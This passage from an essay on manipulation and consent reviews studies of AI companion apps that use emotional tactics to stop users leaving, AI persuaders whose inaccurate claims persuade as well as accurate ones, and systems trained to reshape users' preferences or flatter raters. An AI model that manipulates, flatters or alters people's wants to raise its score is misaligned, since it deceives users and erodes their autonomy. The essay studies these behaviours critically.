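Many apps that offer AI companions for friendship or romance earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o write the user's side of short chats, ended each chat with a goodbye, and collected 1,200 replies. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used one.

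In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each person got one of six replies, chosen at random, and could keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea not to leave, because it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
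| A protest that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered it | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A remark that it wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that enjoyment explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five tactics. A company that treated time in the app as a sign of value would still conclude that "one more thing" made the chat six times as valuable as a polite farewell. It would also count one person's reply to the arm-grabbing, "weirdo...", as engagement. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a tactic. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving,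 and 43% replied politely, apparently to avoid being rude to the chatbot.

These replies are the clearest case of manipulation in any of the experiments. Pleading and grabbing put pressure on people without giving them a better reason to stay. "One more thing" is a less clear case, because curiosity is a fair reason to stay, and the reply is a trick only if the chatbot has nothing worth hearing. The researchers told participants to say goodbye, so the study does not show that the replies overcame an existing wish to leave.

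The trickery definition is awkward to apply to a chatbot because it depends on what the influencer considers faulty, and a language model may not consider anything faulty. It is easier to apply to a company that finds out what its chatbot tells departing users and leaves it unchanged.

### Raising money for charity

An AI can also influence people by giving them reasons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser, or with an AI that discussed something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, with prizes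 for the best performers, and came from a firm that had collected for the same charity for seven years.

The researchers had told Claude to explain concretely what individual donations achieve. If its explanations were accurate, they counted as persuasion under all three definitions, and a donor who gave more because she learned what her money would do may have chosen better by her own standards. The donation result alone therefore shows that Claude influenced people, but not that it manipulated them.

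Hackenburg and colleagues' related experiments on political attitudes give some reason for doubt. AI persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which partners had made things up. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than coached debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

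If false claims persuade a person as well as true ones, her agreement depends little on whether the case is sound, however reasonable each step seems to her. A tactic can therefore weaken her yes as evidence of what she values while appearing to offer only reasons. It is less clear whether the tactic counts as bypassing her reason. She reads the claims and thinks about them, but nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

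About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the donors another £1 and asked again. They could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the fundraisers. So neither seems to have had a lasting effect on how much people wanted to give, though this doesn't mean the donors regretted their first gift.

### Preferences that fit the options

Other influences change a person's preferences for years. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form because they can't have something else. Suppose a woman grows up in a town where employers don't hire women, and she comes to prefer staying at home. When a factory later offers her a job, she turns it down.

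Her refusal is sincere, nobody tricked or pressured her when the offer came, and the factory must respect her decision. But her refusal can still be weak evidence about whether the job would have suited her. Suppose her upbringing has cut the share of good job offers she accepts from 80% to 30%, while she still accepts 20% of bad ones. If an offer had a 50% chance of being good, her refusal lowers that chance only to 47%.

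This calculation assumes that a job can be good for her even if she does not want it, which people who defend her preference may deny. They can point out that nearly everyone's tastes adapt to what is available. A runner who loses the use of her legs may stop caring about races and build a happy life around music. It would be strange to tell her she is wrong about what matters to her. Elster himself distinguished the fox from people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

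The woman's choice would be better evidence if she made it after other women in the town had been working for several years. Similarly, a fox who turns down grapes from a bowl in front of him probably doesn't like grapes.

### Changing the judge

Training can reward an AI system for changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. She comes to enjoy fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

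In their second case, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos that turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He would score each day of these videos at −100 before he changes and +100 afterwards. If a day without them counts as 0, three days of videos score as follows:

| Whose preferences decide the score | Total for three days |
|---|---|
| Bob's before he changed | −300 |
| Bob's after he changed | +300 |
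| Bob's at the start of each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |

The earlier and later Bob can agree about everything that happened over the three days and still give opposite verdicts, because their preferences differ. A system that collects his score each day does best by converting him if he stays for at least three days. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this incentive. In their analysis, standard RLHF comes closer to using the later self's verdict, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore score well by flattering them or sounding authoritative.

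The fact that the system produced the later Bob is not enough reason to side with the earlier one. Suppose the system offers piano lessons, which Bob dreads now and would come to love. Most people would then side with the later Bob, even though the scores could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues note that retelling their own example can make the influence seem desirable without changing any of the numbers.

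Following the earlier self's wishes can also go badly. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he never pursues it. If he became one, he would hate it. An assistant that served his present ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose preferences a system should serve, such as a person's initial preferences, her final ones, or those she would have developed without the system. Each rule either encourages bad influence in some cases or makes the system too cautious. The strictest allows an action only if every version of the person would think it at least as good as doing nothing. It would protect Bob from the conspiracy videos but also rule out the piano lessons. They doubt that any rule is best in every case, but they are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage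 to help each other acceptably without such a rule.

### Every choice has causes

Defenders of choice and consent can reply that every choice is influenced, so if influence alone discredited a choice, no choice would be evidence of what a person values. The woman who bought the car was influenced by her parents, her friends and a lifetime of adverts. Even a well-meaning designer influences users by deciding where to put the buttons. Nor could a critic appeal to what the woman would have wanted without any influence, since no one has ever been free of it.

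This reply defeats any argument that dismisses her answer merely because the design changed it. The laboratory report also changed the woman's answer about the water filter. But influences differ in whether they help a person tell good deals from bad ones. The report makes her more likely to buy a filter if her water contains lead and less likely if it doesn't, whereas the salesman's probe turns the water brown in every house. An observer can compare the two without imagining a person free of all influence.

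Measuring a system's influence on someone requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing, and they accept that those changes may not be good for her either. For example, Alice would still see adverts for burgers without her assistant. Comparing her with this baseline shows how much the assistant changed her, but not whether she is better off.

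### Asking again

One way to test a choice made under the influence of a tactic is to tell the person how the tactic worked, remove it and ask her again. Suppose the buyer who accepted 75 deals learns what the seller did and can cancel any of them for free. If she goes back to judging deals as she did before the tactic, she will cancel 25 of the 35 bad ones. She will keep 40 good deals and 10 bad ones, so the probability that a deal she still accepts is good returns to 80%.

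Telling someone how they were tricked can be enough to undo the trick. It wouldn't help the woman with the salesman in her kitchen, who already knew what he was doing, so someone would have to ask her again after he left. A tactic that bypasses reason may keep working on people who know about it, so the second offer should come in a different form, perhaps in writing from someone else.

Even then, her second answer could mislead. She might cancel a good deal because she is angry with the seller. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app, which could be explained by either annoyance or a new view of the app's value. She might also defend a bad deal to avoid admitting a mistake. If she had no preference until the seller asked, she has no earlier judgment to return to.

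Researchers could check for these problems by making the same offers to a second group without the tactics. An independent adviser would first sort the offers into good and bad for each person, based on goals the person described before seeing the offers. If people who learned about the tactics kept roughly the same mix of good and bad deals as the second group accepted, disclosure would have restored their yes as evidence of what they value.

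The same test would help with the charity donations. Fundraisers could tell donors that they had been talking to an AI, correct any false claims it made, and offer the money back. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive, so correcting the claims would probably matter more than disclosing the AI. If most people still wanted to give the same amount, the AI had persuaded them. If many asked for their money back after reading the corrections, their donations had depended on the false claims.

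Changed wants are harder to test, because the influence has already shaped the person who hears the disclosure. Alice might learn exactly how her assistant soothed her and be grateful. Its developers could also ask her in advance whether she would accept an assistant that might make her care less about her health. If she agreed both before and after the change, the observer could reasonably treat her new preferences as her own. If she refused beforehand but approved afterwards, further disclosure would not help him, and he would need some other reason to favor her earlier or later preferences.
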